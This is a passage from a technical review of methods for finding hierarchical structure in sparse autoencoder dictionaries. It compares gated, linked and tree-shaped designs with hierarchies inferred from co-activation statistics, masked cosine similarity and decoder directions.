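where $\hat{x}_{\text{top}}$ is the copy of $x$ made from the top-level latents alone. Without the second term, a top-level latent could become a mere switch for its sublatents and have no meaning of its own. The sum has the same form as a balance Matryoshka loss with two prefixes, the smaller of which has a weight of 0.1.

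The architecture fixes much of the tree before training begins. The tree has two levels, every parent has the same number of children, and a sublatent never changes its parent. A sublatent fires only when its parent does, so activation coverage is 100%. A latent for question words has 16 slots for sublatents, although Muchane and colleagues show only "What", "Where" and "Who" as examples. A latent for airports also has 16 slots, so the number of children is not evidence of how finely the network divides a concept.

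Training does affect what the sublatents represent and how strongly they fire. Muchane and colleagues also applied the design to Gemma's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. For the token "Chicago", a latent for US states had a strongly active sublatent for Midwestern states. A latent for large cities fired more strongly than the one for states, but its sublatent barely fired. Most sublatents in this test were barely active. Because the design always selects a sublatent, a very weak activation is the only sign that a parent has no relevant child for the input. For activations from inside the model, Muchane and colleagues displayed only cases with strongly active sublatents, so those cases don't show how often sublatents barely fire.

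The gate also doesn't determine how a sublatent relates to its parent. The latent for marriage has sublatents for "divorce", "engagement" and "marriage". A latent for the San Francisco Bay Area has one for Stanford, and the latent for airports has one for airport size. These are all details that matter when the parent is the topic, but none is a kind of the parent in the way that a corgi is a kind of dog. The architecture only requires a sublatent to help with reconstruction when its parent is active, and a related topic can do that as well as a special case can.

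Absorption also remains possible, because the gate only prevents a latent from being absorbed by its own sublatents. The "corgi" sublatent of "dog" can fire only when "dog" does, so it can't replace "dog". But "corgi" may also get a top-level latent, which could fire on corgis in place of "dog".

Dead latents, which never fire, are not much of a problem here. Muchane and colleagues added a penalty that pushes each top-level encoder direction to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of the other latents. They hoped this would discourage duplicates, such as several "dog" latents, but are unsure whether it does. The penalty did keep the share of latents that did not fire for a million tokens well under 1%. They acknowledge that some latents are still hard to interpret and that reconstruction is far from perfect, and they leave open whether more design changes would help or whether dictionary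 learning has reached a basic limit.

### Four dictionaries with links between them

In the Luo HSAE, the children together substitute for their parent, whereas in the Muchane H-SAE a child adds detail to its parent. Luo and colleagues train four SAEs at once, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 50 for each. Every SAE reconstructs the whole activation vector, so each token receives four complete descriptions, from coarse to fine. The coarsest may describe a corgi with a "dog" latent, and a finer one may use a "corgi" latent that includes everything the "dog" latent represented.

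Let $f_{\ell,i}(x)$ be the contribution of latent $i$ at level $\ell$, meaning its activation times its decoder direction, and let $C_{\ell,i}$ be the set of its children at the next finer level. The loss includes, for each parent, the term

$$\rho\, \Big\lVert f_{\ell,i}(x) - \sum_{j \in C_{\ell,i}} f_{\ell+1,j}(x) \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \rho = 0.01.$$

Suppose on the word "corgi" the "dog" latent contributes three units along a dog direction, and its "corgi" child contributes the same three units plus one unit along a direction at right angles. The squared difference is 1, which adds 0.01 to the loss. If the "dog" latent were inactive while the child stayed active, the squared difference would be 10 and would add 0.1. The term thus discourages absorption between linked levels. But it reaches zero only if the children add nothing to what the parent already contributes, so it also penalizes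 the detail that distinguishes them from the parent. Luo and colleagues found that large values of $\rho$ worsened reconstruction.

Their second mechanism is random substitution. At each training step, every parent has a 5% chance of having its contribution replaced by the sum of its children's contributions, and the parent's SAE must reconstruct the input from the resulting mixture. A parent and its children therefore have to be roughly interchangeable. (The printed formula has the probabilities the other way round and would keep the parent only 5% of the time, which is presumably a slip.)

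Every 5,000 steps, each latent at a finer level is reassigned to a parent, the latent in the next coarser SAE with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% of candidates with the lowest similarity have no parent until the next update. A single pass over the 100 million activation vectors takes about 98,000 steps, which allows about 19 updates. Luo and colleagues got nearly the same results when they chose parents by decoder direction or by how often two latents fire together.

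This reassignment is an inference step inside training. Luo and colleagues apply the same rule to separately trained SAEs to infer a hierarchy for comparison, but there it runs once, after training, and can't affect the latents. In the Luo HSAE, a link makes the loss pull two latents together, which probably makes the same link more likely to be chosen again at the next update. This can strengthen accidental links as well as links that reflect a real but faint relation.

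Ablations suggest which parts of the design matter. Luo and colleagues predicted that a parent would fire whenever at least one of its children did, then measured the mismatch with its actual firing. The mismatch was 21.3 for the full design, 29.7 without the parent–children term, 22.2 without random substitution, and 24.2 when the tree was frozen early in training. But the loss trains parents to match their children, so these numbers mostly measure how well each version met its training objective.

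Another variant allowed each parent at most two children and scored 22.8. Luo and colleagues take the gap as a sign that concepts in language models naturally have many branches. However, the dictionary sizes limit what this comparison can show. Each SAE has twice as many latents as the one before, and a fifth of its latents have no parent, so the average parent has 1.6 children at every level, regardless of the network. Training can only change how unevenly those children are distributed among the parents.

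The number of links is also fixed in advance. The three finer SAEs have 28,672 latents in total, and 80% of them receive a parent, which gives about 23,000 links. Activations with no hierarchy would produce just as many. The 20% of latents with the lowest similarity to any parent are left unassigned, regardless of how high or low that similarity is.

A child latent in the Luo HSAE can fire when its parent doesn't. In the main experiment, the parent was active on about 77% of a child's firings, and training could have produced a much lower figure. Activation coverage is therefore more informative here than under a hard gate, though the loss does reward it. Readers can also inspect the examples on which each latent fires. One latent for science, technology and research had a child for scientific disciplines. Below that child were two latents, one for the words "science" and "scientists" and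 the other for names such as "biology" and "physics". The loss doesn't specify such categories, though one of the two lowest latents seems to track particular words more than a concept.

Luo and colleagues list the fixed number of levels as a limitation, since some concepts may need more depth than others. They also can't tell whether the remaining cases where a child fires without its parent come from a flaw in the method or from some activations not being hierarchical. A hard gate would not settle this, because it would prevent such cases from appearing.

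### A gate within one dictionary

The Tree SAE has such a gate. It divides a single dictionary into layers (which have nothing to do with the layers of the network) and assigns each latent a parent from any earlier layer. A latent may also belong to an imaginary root, in which case it fires freely. For any other latent $i$ with parent $p(i)$, the final activation is

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f_{p(i)}^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

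Because the parent's activation has also passed through a gate, a feature can be active only if all its ancestors are. This is the same rule as in 2010, but it now holds without exception, and the tree is no longer fixed in advance.

The loss requires each layer, together with all earlier ones, to reconstruct the input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recons}}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t - x \Big\rVert^2,$$

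where $\hat{x}_t$ is the contribution of layer $t$. This is the Matryoshka loss with the layers of the tree as its blocks, so the pressure toward hedging in small prefixes should affect the first layer too.

Cao and colleagues require a parent to fire with its child, and they also require both decoder directions to point toward the child's concept, so that the two latents represent it together. They argue that the gate and the cumulative loss together guarantee that the parent's direction points toward the concept, and support the claim with a simplified case of two latents and one concept. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosine similarities of the parent's and the child's directions with the concept's direction, and suppose the two latents' directions are orthogonal. At the best activations, the ordinary loss is $1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2$ and the cumulative loss is $2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$. If the parent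 is unrelated to the concept and the child matches it exactly, the ordinary loss is at its minimum of 0, but the cumulative loss is 1 and falls as the parent's direction turns toward the concept.

However, the cumulative loss is lowest when $S_p = 1$ and $S_c = 0$, so the parent represents the child's concept and the child represents nothing, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. The simplified case also has no other latents. In a real dictionary, many first-layer latents fire on the same token, and any of them may do the reconstruction that the parent does in the proof. Cao and colleagues report that their trained trees still contain pairs that fail the requirement, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to full-size dictionaries.

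Most of the experiments use GPT-2 Small and dictionaries of 24,576 latents. In the two-layer version, 6,144 latents can act as parents and 18,432 as children. At an L0 of 32, about 26 of the active latents come from the first layer and only 6 from the second, although the second holds three quarters of the dictionary. Because so few children are active at once, and each can fire only when its parent is active, a child whose parent is rarely active may never fire and so never be trained.

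Reassignment is meant to rescue such latents. The Tree SAE records the total reconstruction error on the inputs where each parent is active. A parent with a large total either fires often or leaves much unexplained, so additional children could be useful there. If parent $p$ has a total of $C_p$ and $k_p$ children, each child's share is $C_p / k_p$, and the procedure chooses the numbers of children to make the smallest share as large as possible. It allocates child slots one at a time, each to the parent where the new child's share would be largest.

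Suppose three parents have totals of 12, 6 and 2, and there are four children to assign. The first child goes to the parent with 12. A second child there would have a share of 6, as would a first child of the parent with 6, so these two parents get one child each. The last child's possible shares are 4, 3 and 2, so it goes to the parent with 12. The three parents end up with three children, one child and none.

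These numbers are only targets, because the Tree SAE moves a child only if it is dead, meaning silent for more than 10 million tokens. The child goes to the first parent that has a vacancy and fires at least once in 50,000 tokens. Reassignment first happens after 3,000 training steps and then at longer intervals of up to 10,000 steps. Halfway through training, all latents still dead move to the root, where they can fire without an active parent.

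This procedure reassigns dead latents to balance load, without comparing what a parent and a child respond to. A dead latent may end up under "animal" because "animal" is common and poorly reconstructed, and only afterward learn to fire on dogs. It could just as easily learn to fire on leashes, if leashes account for much of the error on inputs where "animal" is active. Cao and colleagues do not describe how children get their first parents, which matters because a child that stays alive keeps its first parent throughout training.

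Activation coverage is again 100% by construction, and the cumulative loss encourages a general first layer. Whether a child is related to its parent depends on training. An unrelated parent can easily satisfy the gate, because any activation above zero opens it. In one Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues found a latent for expressions of time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning", that also fired weakly on political words. It was active every time a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, so coverage alone would make the political latent a child of the time latent.

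Other trees look more sensible. In one, a general latent has a branch for company names that divides into narrower groups. Siblings in these trees fire together less than 3% of the time on average, so they do seem to cover different cases. This result is informative because the Tree SAE doesn't forbid siblings from overlapping, although each token's L0 has few places for children, which leaves little room for overlap.

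Cao and colleagues acknowledge dead latents as their main limitation. In a four-layer test, reassignment brought the share of dead latents close to zero, whereas 8% of the third layer was dead without it. That test also applied an auxiliary loss to every layer to revive dead latents. In the main experiments, they applied this loss only to the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead, and the Tree SAE had more of them than other SAEs. They doubt that a better assignment procedure can solve the problem and instead suggest a softer gate, which would bring the design closer to the Luo HSAE.

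### One parent per child

All three designs allow a child at most one parent, but many concepts have several. A corgi is a dog and, in much writing about Britain, also a royal pet. The Muchane H-SAE can store the concept twice, as a sublatent of each parent, but the tree then has two separate latents and no record that they represent the same concept. The Luo HSAE links the child to the more similar parent, even if the difference in similarity is tiny. In the Tree SAE, the choice may depend on which parent had an open slot when the child was dead. A missing link in any of these trees is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the relation, because the designs rule out a second parent from the start.

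## The case for inferring a hierarchy: co-activation statistics

In an inferred hierarchy, a "corgi" latent can have two parents or none. If two latents in a flat dictionary fire as a parent and child would, no training rule imposed that relationship.

An inferred hierarchy can also vary in its number of links. Grandien and colleagues trained flat TopK SAEs on image representations from CLIP, Gemma 4, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. The inferred graphs had about 3,000 links for CLIP, 1,400 for Gemma 4, and 1,100 for DINOv2. A Muchane H-SAE of about the same size had 5,776 links every time, since its architecture fixes the number. The counts for the CLIP graph imply an average of about 1.5 parents per child, which a strict tree would not allow. CLIP and DINOv2 processed the same images, so the difference between their graphs comes from the networks. It may not reflect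 a difference in hierarchy, though, since Grandien and colleagues attribute it to DINOv2's image vectors being much less similar to one another on average, so that fewer latents fire together.

Inferring the hierarchy after training also leaves the latents unchanged, so an accidental link can't strengthen itself as it can in the Luo HSAE. A researcher can rebuild the graph from the same dictionary with a different threshold or body of text and check which links remain. Doing this with an imposed hierarchy requires retraining. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) add in *CFM* that a taxonomy chosen in advance may not match the representations a model uses, and that computing the relations from data avoids this mismatch.

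### Counting joint firings

Most inferred hierarchies start from co-activation, meaning how often two latents fire on the same input. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000,000 tokens through a network and its dictionary. An "animal" latent fires on 30,000 tokens, a "dog" latent on 5,000, and both fire on 4,900. The counts give two conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{animal} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{4{,}900}{5{,}000} = 0.98, \qquad P(\text{dog} \mid \text{animal}) = \frac{4{,}900}{30{,}000} \approx 0.16.$$

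Activation coverage is the probability that the parent latent fires given that the child fires. The gap between this and the probability of the child given the parent determines the direction of the link, since nearly every dog token is an animal token but only one in six animal tokens is a dog token. If both probabilities were close to 1, the latents would fire on almost the same tokens and would more likely be duplicates than parent and child.

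Coverage has to be compared with a baseline, because a latent that fires frequently will often coincide with unrelated latents by chance. If "animal" and "dog" fired independently, coverage would equal the base rate of "animal", which is 0.03, and there would be about 150 joint firings. The actual coverage is 33 times that base rate.

A dense latent might have nothing to do with dogs but still fire on 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the text, including 4,950 of the 5,000 dog tokens. Its coverage is 0.99, so a ranking by coverage puts it ahead of "animal", but that coverage is only about five times its base rate of 0.2.

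Absorption causes the opposite error. If the "dog" latent fires in place of "animal" on most dog tokens, leaving only 490 joint firings, coverage drops to 0.098 and the inferred hierarchy omits the true link.

| Candidate parent of "dog" | Tokens on which it fires | Joint firings with "dog" | P(parent given child) | P(child given parent) | Coverage divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
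| "Animal" | 30,000 | 4,900 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 33 |
| Unrelated dense latent | 200,000 | 4,950 | 0.99 | 0.025 | 5 |
| "Animal" after absorption | 25,590 | 490 | 0.098 | 0.019 | 3.8 |

Dividing by the base rate exposes the dense latent in this example, but it isn't a general fix. The ratio is the same whichever latent is treated as the parent, so it can't determine the direction of the relationship. Because coverage can't exceed 1, a latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens can't score above 5, even if it represents a good general concept. After absorption, the real parent scores 3.8, which is below the dense latent's score.

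Lowering the coverage threshold enough to recover the absorbed link doesn't work either, because at a threshold of 0.09, any latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens would count as a parent of nearly every latent it is independent of.

### From counts to a graph

Wittenmayer and colleagues built their graph from a weighted version of coverage. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP's representations of image patches, each image being a grid of 14 by 14 patches, with an average of 12 latents active per patch. For a candidate parent $p$ and child $c$, they computed

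$$C_{pc} = \frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ active}} f_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ active}} f_c(x)},$$

where $x$ runs over patches and $f_c(x)$ is the child's activation. Strong firings of the child therefore count for more. If "dog" fires at 9 on a patch where "animal" is active and at 1 on a patch where it is not, plain coverage is 0.5 and the weighted version is 0.9. The parent's strength doesn't enter the formula.

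A latent becomes a parent when $C_{pc}$ reaches 0.75. Wittenmayer and colleagues chose this threshold by inspecting the resulting hierarchies and taking the lowest value that avoided spurious children. They report that it also works well on other SAEs and datasets. Still, a person's idea of a sensible hierarchy influences this step, though it didn't influence the dictionary's training.

Counting by patch removes some of the links that only reflect what happens to appear together in the data. Cows and fields often appear in the same photograph, so counts over whole images could make one the parent of the other, but a patch that shows a cow usually doesn't show much field. Counting by token probably removes fewer of these links in a language model, because the activation vector at one word also carries information about the words before it. Counting by patch also doesn't separate parts from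 kinds, because a patch that shows a turtle's shell also shows a turtle. Wittenmayer and colleagues accept the shell as a child of "turtle" alongside "leatherback turtle".

Wittenmayer and colleagues tested the links in two ways, one of which was a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw images for 990 linked pairs and 110 random pairs and rated how related the two concepts were on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated most linked pairs as mostly or fully related. However, the researchers discarded participants who rated a random pair above 3, which lowers the random pairs' scores and makes them a weaker null comparison. The survey also measured only whether concepts were related, which is a much weaker condition than one being the parent of the other.

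The other test checked the direction of the links. A language model, GPT-5.5, examined images for 1,000 linked pairs. It found both concepts coherent in 727 pairs and a clear direction in 376 of those. Its direction matched the graph's in 300 of the 376, or 80%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But in nearly half of the pairs with two coherent concepts, it identified no clear parent. Co-activation seems to be better at finding related concepts than at finding which one is the parent.

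The dictionary also wasn't flat, since Wittenmayer and colleagues trained it with a Matryoshka loss over six prefixes. In a Matryoshka dictionary, a later latent only has to supply what the earlier ones leave out, so its direction may mean little without its parent's. The latents' names show this effect. Wittenmayer and colleagues name each latent with the word whose CLIP vector is closest to its decoder direction. For one specific latent, this gave "Inspiron", a brand of laptop, but after they added the direction of its parent, "potatoes", the closest name was "baked potato". Training had already arranged these latents into general ones and refinements, and the co-activation counts recovered some of that arrangement.

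Wittenmayer and colleagues go as far as to say that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs lack the ability to yield semantic hierarchies. The flat TopK graph for CLIP counts against this, because Grandien and colleagues obtained it with the same weighted formula. Their full procedure was:

1. Record which latents fire on 500,000 images, and drop latents that fire on fewer than 20.
2. Compute the weighted coverage for every ordered pair of latents, and draw a link where it is at least 0.9.
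3. Find each root (a latent with no parent), and drop it if it has fewer than five descendants. Its descendants go too, unless they also belong to a larger family.
4. Drop any latent whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary, which here means about 307 children.
5. Remove redundant links. If "animal" leads to "dog" and "dog" leads to "corgi", a direct link from "animal" to "corgi" adds nothing. This step is called transitive reduction.

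Each of these steps can change the hierarchy. The minimum of 20 firings, for instance, is low. Ignoring the weights, a child that fires on 20 images is linked to any parent that fires on at least 18 of them. A pair whose true coverage is only 0.8 will pass that test about one time in five, and 6,144 latents make almost 38 million ordered pairs. Dropping small families removes much of the noise, but it also deletes a general concept that has only three special cases. The limit on children is meant to remove latents that are nearly always active, and without it the flat dictionary produced a larger graph with less coherent latents. However, the limit would also remove a very general concept with several hundred real children.

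Grandien and colleagues also varied the threshold. Very high values shrank the graphs noticeably, while the comparison between types of SAE stayed much the same. So the number of links in an inferred hierarchy depends on the threshold and isn't a property of the network alone, but a difference in that number between two networks analyzed in the same way can reflect a real difference between them.

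An earlier procedure assumed more of the hierarchy's structure in advance. Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, proposed that SAEs contain "feature families", or clusters of related concepts. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the method in full. They trained SAEs on embeddings (single vectors that each represent a whole text) of about 425,000 abstracts from astrophysics and computer science. They kept the latents that scored well on interpretability. For each pair of these, they divided the number of times both latents fired by the number of times one of them fired, and dropped values below 0.1. From the remaining links they computed a maximum spanning tree, the loop-free set of links with the greatest total strength, and pointed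 each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. They then removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller, overlapping families.

Whatever the data, a maximum spanning tree over ten connected latents has nine links and no loops. Frequency alone decides which latent in each linked pair is the parent. The tree shape is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy, even though training the flat SAE did not impose one.

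O'Neill and colleagues also found that in their smallest astrophysics SAE, a parent and child fired together about 11 times as often as two siblings did, as one would expect if a family consists of one general topic and several separate special cases. In their largest computer science SAE, the ratio was only 1.2. Even a high ratio needs to be compared with a baseline, because it can arise by chance. Suppose a parent fires on 20% of abstracts and each of its children on 2%, all independently. Parent and child then fire together on 0.4% of abstracts and two siblings on 0.04%, which gives a ratio of 10 without any hierarchy. Such a parent would also pass the threshold of 0.1 with every child by chance.

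### Masked cosine similarity

Plain coverage treats a faint firing and a strong one alike. Masked cosine similarity takes the strengths into account. It compares the activations of two latents only on the inputs where the child is active, and ignores all others:

$$\text{MCS}(p, c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_p(x)\, f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_p(x)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_c(x)^2}}.$$

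Suppose "dog" fires on three tokens, with activations of 2, 4 and 6. If "animal" has activations of 1, 2 and 3 on those tokens, the score is 1. If its activations are 3, 2 and 1, the score is 0.71, although coverage is 100% in both cases. The score falls when a parent weakens as its child gets stronger, which is the pattern seen in soft absorption.

It doesn't detect a parent that is weak throughout. Multiplying all of the parent's activations by 0.01 leaves the score unchanged, because a cosine depends on the pattern of the numbers and not on their size. One variant therefore scales the score by the latents' maximum activations, to remove spurious weak firings. Another replaces every activation with 1 or 0 before computing the score. The formula then reduces to

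$$\text{MCS}_{\text{binary}}(p, c) = \frac{n_{pc}}{\sqrt{n_{pc}}\,\sqrt{n_c}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_{pc}}{n_c}},$$

where $n_{pc}$ is the number of joint firings and $n_c$ the number of times the child fires. This is the square root of coverage, so it ranks candidate parents in exactly the same order and also puts the dense latent from the example ahead of "animal".

Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the measure, with or without scaling and with either full activations or activations reduced to 1 and 0. The unscaled binary version found the largest share of pairs that passed their own test for hierarchy, and the scaled version with full activations found the smallest. They ran the comparison on Tree SAEs, where the gate may have given a binary measure an advantage that it wouldn't have in a flat dictionary.

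The choice between coverage and masked cosine similarity can determine whether any hierarchy is found. Grandien and colleagues got an empty graph from the MP-SAE with weighted coverage, but a graph of about 500 latents with masked cosine similarity. In the second graph, a parent was active on only 12% of its child's firings on average, and by the researchers' measure of abstractness, nearly all the children were more general than their parents. They conclude that this graph has no semantic meaning. Being able to analyze one dictionary in many ways is useful if researchers report all the analyses, but it also makes it easy to keep trying until a hierarchy appears.

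### False parents from dense and weak activations

In a Tree SAE with four layers, Cao and colleagues found a real counterpart to the dense latent in the worked example. It fired on 20% of the test tokens and had no meaning they could identify. Its decoder direction lay close to the first principal component, the direction along which the network's activations vary most. Most of the rarer latents that they could interpret had perfect coverage with it, so coverage alone would make it the parent of a large part of the dictionary. A limit on the number of children would probably remove it.

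Such a limit doesn't help with the "time" latent in another Tree SAE, because that latent isn't dense. Cao and colleagues examined three of its children. Two were good, firing on narrower cases of the same kind of expression. The third was the latent for party names, and the "time" latent fired only faintly on those names. Ignoring a parent's faint firings would remove this link, but it would also remove real ones, because a true parent fires faintly when its child has partly absorbed it.

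Both cases come from Tree SAEs, so the gate may have produced the joint firings. Cao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a Matryoshka SAE, where one latent had 98% coverage of another that represented a completely different concept. In their example from a flat TopK SAE, one latent had five children with coverage above 98%, all related in meaning to it. One example can't show that flat dictionaries produce fewer mismatches, but it would be a mistake to assume that they produce them as often as gated ones.

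### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues' remedy for false parents is the other requirement behind the Tree SAE, that both latents point toward the child's concept. If $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions of the parent and child, and $d_c^*$ is the true direction of the child's concept, all of length 1, the reconstruction score is

$$S_{\text{res}}(p, c) = \min\left( d_c^{*\top} d_c,\ d_c^{*\top} d_p \right).$$

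Only the smaller of the two similarities counts, so both have to be high. A latent for "animal" supplies part of "dog", so it should have some similarity with the dog direction. A dense latent without meaning should have almost none, even if it fires often on dogs.

The formula requires $d_c^*$, which nobody knows. Cao and colleagues estimate it by training a linear probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all others, and they use the probe's weights as the direction. The child's own encoder direction would be a cheaper substitute, but it fails for a reason they derive from a simplified case with two latents. If $k$ is the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions, training brings the child's encoder direction close to $d_c - k\,d_p$. Its similarity with the parent's decoder direction is then

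$$(d_c - k\,d_p)^{\top} d_p = k - k = 0.$$

The encoder avoids the parent's direction, which keeps the child from responding to what the parent already covers. A true parent therefore looks no more related to the child than a false parent does.

The probe makes the two false parents easy to identify. Cao and colleagues took the ten latents with the highest coverage under the dense latent and ranked the whole dictionary by similarity to each one's probe. The dense latent appeared only within the top 20,000 of 24,576. The "time" latent was much less similar to the probe for party names than to the probes for its two good children. For larger comparisons, Cao and colleagues pass a pair if both decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary most similar to the child's probe.

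The reconstruction condition can't replace coverage. For example, one of the good children of the "time" latent represents "Monday", but the "time" latent was only the third most similar latent to the "Monday" latent's probe. The second was a latent for numerical prefixes, which fires on word pieces such as "Mon" and "Poly". The prefix latent would be the better candidate for a parent based on direction alone, but the "time" latent is better on coverage because it is general enough to fire wherever the "Monday" latent does.

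In flat TopK dictionaries, the coverage and reconstruction conditions tend to agree. Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents and took the 20 latents with the highest coverage under each. At every sparsity level they tried, pairs with higher coverage passed the reconstruction test more often. This gives some support to inferring a hierarchy from co-activation, because coverage in a flat dictionary carries information about meaning that doesn't come from a gate.

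The probe has its own weaknesses. In the first-letter test, the labels came from spelling and did not depend on the SAE. Here they come from the child latent itself, so if a "dog" latent also fires on "hot dog", the probe learns to include hot dogs. The probe may also learn whatever tends to accompany the concept. If leashes always appear with dogs in the text, the probe for "leash" could easily contain some of the dog direction, and "dog" would then meet both conditions for being a parent of "leash" only because the two appear together.

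Adding a condition can only remove links. The absorbed "animal" latent in the worked example might well pass the reconstruction test, because the network's representation at the word "dog" still includes its direction, but its coverage of 0.098 has already excluded it.

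## Inferring a hierarchy from decoder directions and from dictionaries of different sizes

When absorption stops a parent feature from firing, researchers can't detect it from firing patterns, but the child's decoder direction still contains part of the parent's direction. They can therefore look for a hierarchy by comparing decoder directions within one dictionary or between a small dictionary and a large one.

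### What similar directions mean

The usual measure of similarity between two latents is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Suppose a parent feature has direction $f_1$, its two children have directions $f_2$ and $f_3$, and all three are orthogonal unit vectors. The latents' similarity then depends on whether the dictionary has absorbed the parent.

| Pair of latents | Decoder directions (before scaling to length 1) | Cosine similarity |
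|---|---|---|
| Parent and child, faithful dictionary | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0 |
| Parent and child, after absorption | $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ | 0.71 |
| Two siblings, after absorption | $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 + f_3$ | 0.50 |
| Duplicates | $f_2$ and $f_2$ | 1 |

In the faithful dictionary, the decoder directions of a parent and its child are no more similar than those of unrelated features such as "dog" and "comma". They become similar only when the child latent takes on part of the parent's direction. In a real dictionary, a similarity of 0.6 could indicate a parent and child or two siblings, and a much higher one probably indicates near-duplicates. Similarity is also symmetric, so it can't be used to tell which of two latents is the parent.

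Some latents have similar decoder directions without being hierarchically related. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that when a network represents a concept as a curve or surface instead of a single direction, SAEs cover it with many local, partly redundant latents. If a network arranged years along a curve, for example, the latents for 1987 and 1988 would have similar directions, but neither year is a kind of the other.

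Surface properties of words can interfere too. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searched the decoder directions of Gemma 2 2B for parallelograms, such as one in which "man" relates to "woman" as "king" does to "queen", and found mostly noise. To find out why, the researchers examined the model's early activations and found that the main direction of difference between words tracked word length. "Austria" and "Switzerland" may therefore look less alike than their meanings suggest because one name is longer.

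Hierarchy can be defined without directions. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of data points, so a child concept is a subset of its parent regardless of where the two directions point. They find that concepts and latents can match many-to-many, and they organize the matches in a lattice, which allows a concept to have several parents.

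### Cutting a clustering into parents and children

Agglomerative clustering turns similarities into a tree. It starts with each latent in its own group, merges the two most similar groups, and repeats until one group is left. Suppose the similarity between "corgi" and "poodle" is 0.8, between either of them and "Siamese cat" is 0.5, and between "comma" and any of the three is 0.05. If the similarity of two groups is the average similarity between members of one and members of the other, the algorithm joins "corgi" and "poodle" at 0.8, adds "Siamese cat" at 0.5, and adds "comma" at 0.05.

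To get parents and children, a researcher has to cut this tree, and the number of cuts determines the depth of the hierarchy. A cut at 0.6 groups the two dog latents and leaves the other latents ungrouped. A cut at 0.3 adds the cat latent to the dogs. Using both cuts gives a group of pets with a group of dogs inside it, while using only one gives a single layer of parents.

The parents in such a tree are groups of latents. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent, the algorithm treats it as another leaf and may place it beside "corgi", but never above it. Someone still has to work out what each group means. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds a tree of latents by repeated grouping and acknowledges that clustering alone is not enough. It summarizes each parent using typical children, extreme children, individual latents further down the tree, and nearby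 latents just outside the group. The tree is meant to help researchers navigate a large dictionary, and it can do this well even if it doesn't match the network's own organization.

Like a maximum spanning tree, agglomerative clustering returns a complete tree for any input, even random directions. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions (the width of Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors), the most similar pair would have a cosine similarity of about 0.12, and the algorithm would merge that pair first. Similarities between directions can still be evidence of hierarchy if groups merge at values well above those for random directions, or if the similarities fit a tree closely, as measured by the cophenetic correlation, for example.

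Li and colleagues compared real directions with random ones, though for a few large groups and not for a full tree. They recorded which latents fired in the same 256-token blocks across 50,000 documents, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They then grouped latents that tended to fire together, without using the decoder directions. With two groups, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split mainly into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

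Li and colleagues next grouped the same latents by cosine similarity alone. The two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did when the labels were shuffled. A classifier also predicted a latent's group from its direction, scoring 74 standard deviations higher than it did on random directions. With so many latents, even modest agreement can be hundreds of standard deviations above chance, so these results show that the relation exists but not that it is strong.

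The division of the English group resembles a step down a hierarchy, but Li and colleagues chose the number of groups, and blocks of 256 tokens capture a document's topic more than a word's meaning. The text may explain the groups, since latents for code fire in documents full of code. It less easily explains why latents with similar directions fire together more markedly in layer 12 than in layer 0. This difference could come from what the network computes between those layers or from differences between the two SAEs. Li and colleagues leave open why the structure forms.

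### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

Dictionaries of different sizes provide an order that cosine similarity lacks, because a researcher can take parents from the smaller dictionary and children from the larger one. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, a systematic comparison that moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures how reconstruction changes. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

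For each latent in the larger SAE, Leask and colleagues found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. In GPT-2, adding a latent whose highest similarity was below 0.7 to the smaller SAE usually reduced the reconstruction error. They call these novel latents, because the smaller SAE lacked their information. Adding a latent above 0.7, which they call a reconstruction latent, usually increased the error because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. For example, if the smaller SAE already correctly reconstructs three units along a direction and the new latent adds three more, the squared error rises from 0 to 9.

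They chose the threshold by inspecting the data and set it at 0.4 for Gemma Scope. A similarity of 0.5 therefore counts as a link between two Gemma dictionaries but not between two GPT-2 dictionaries.

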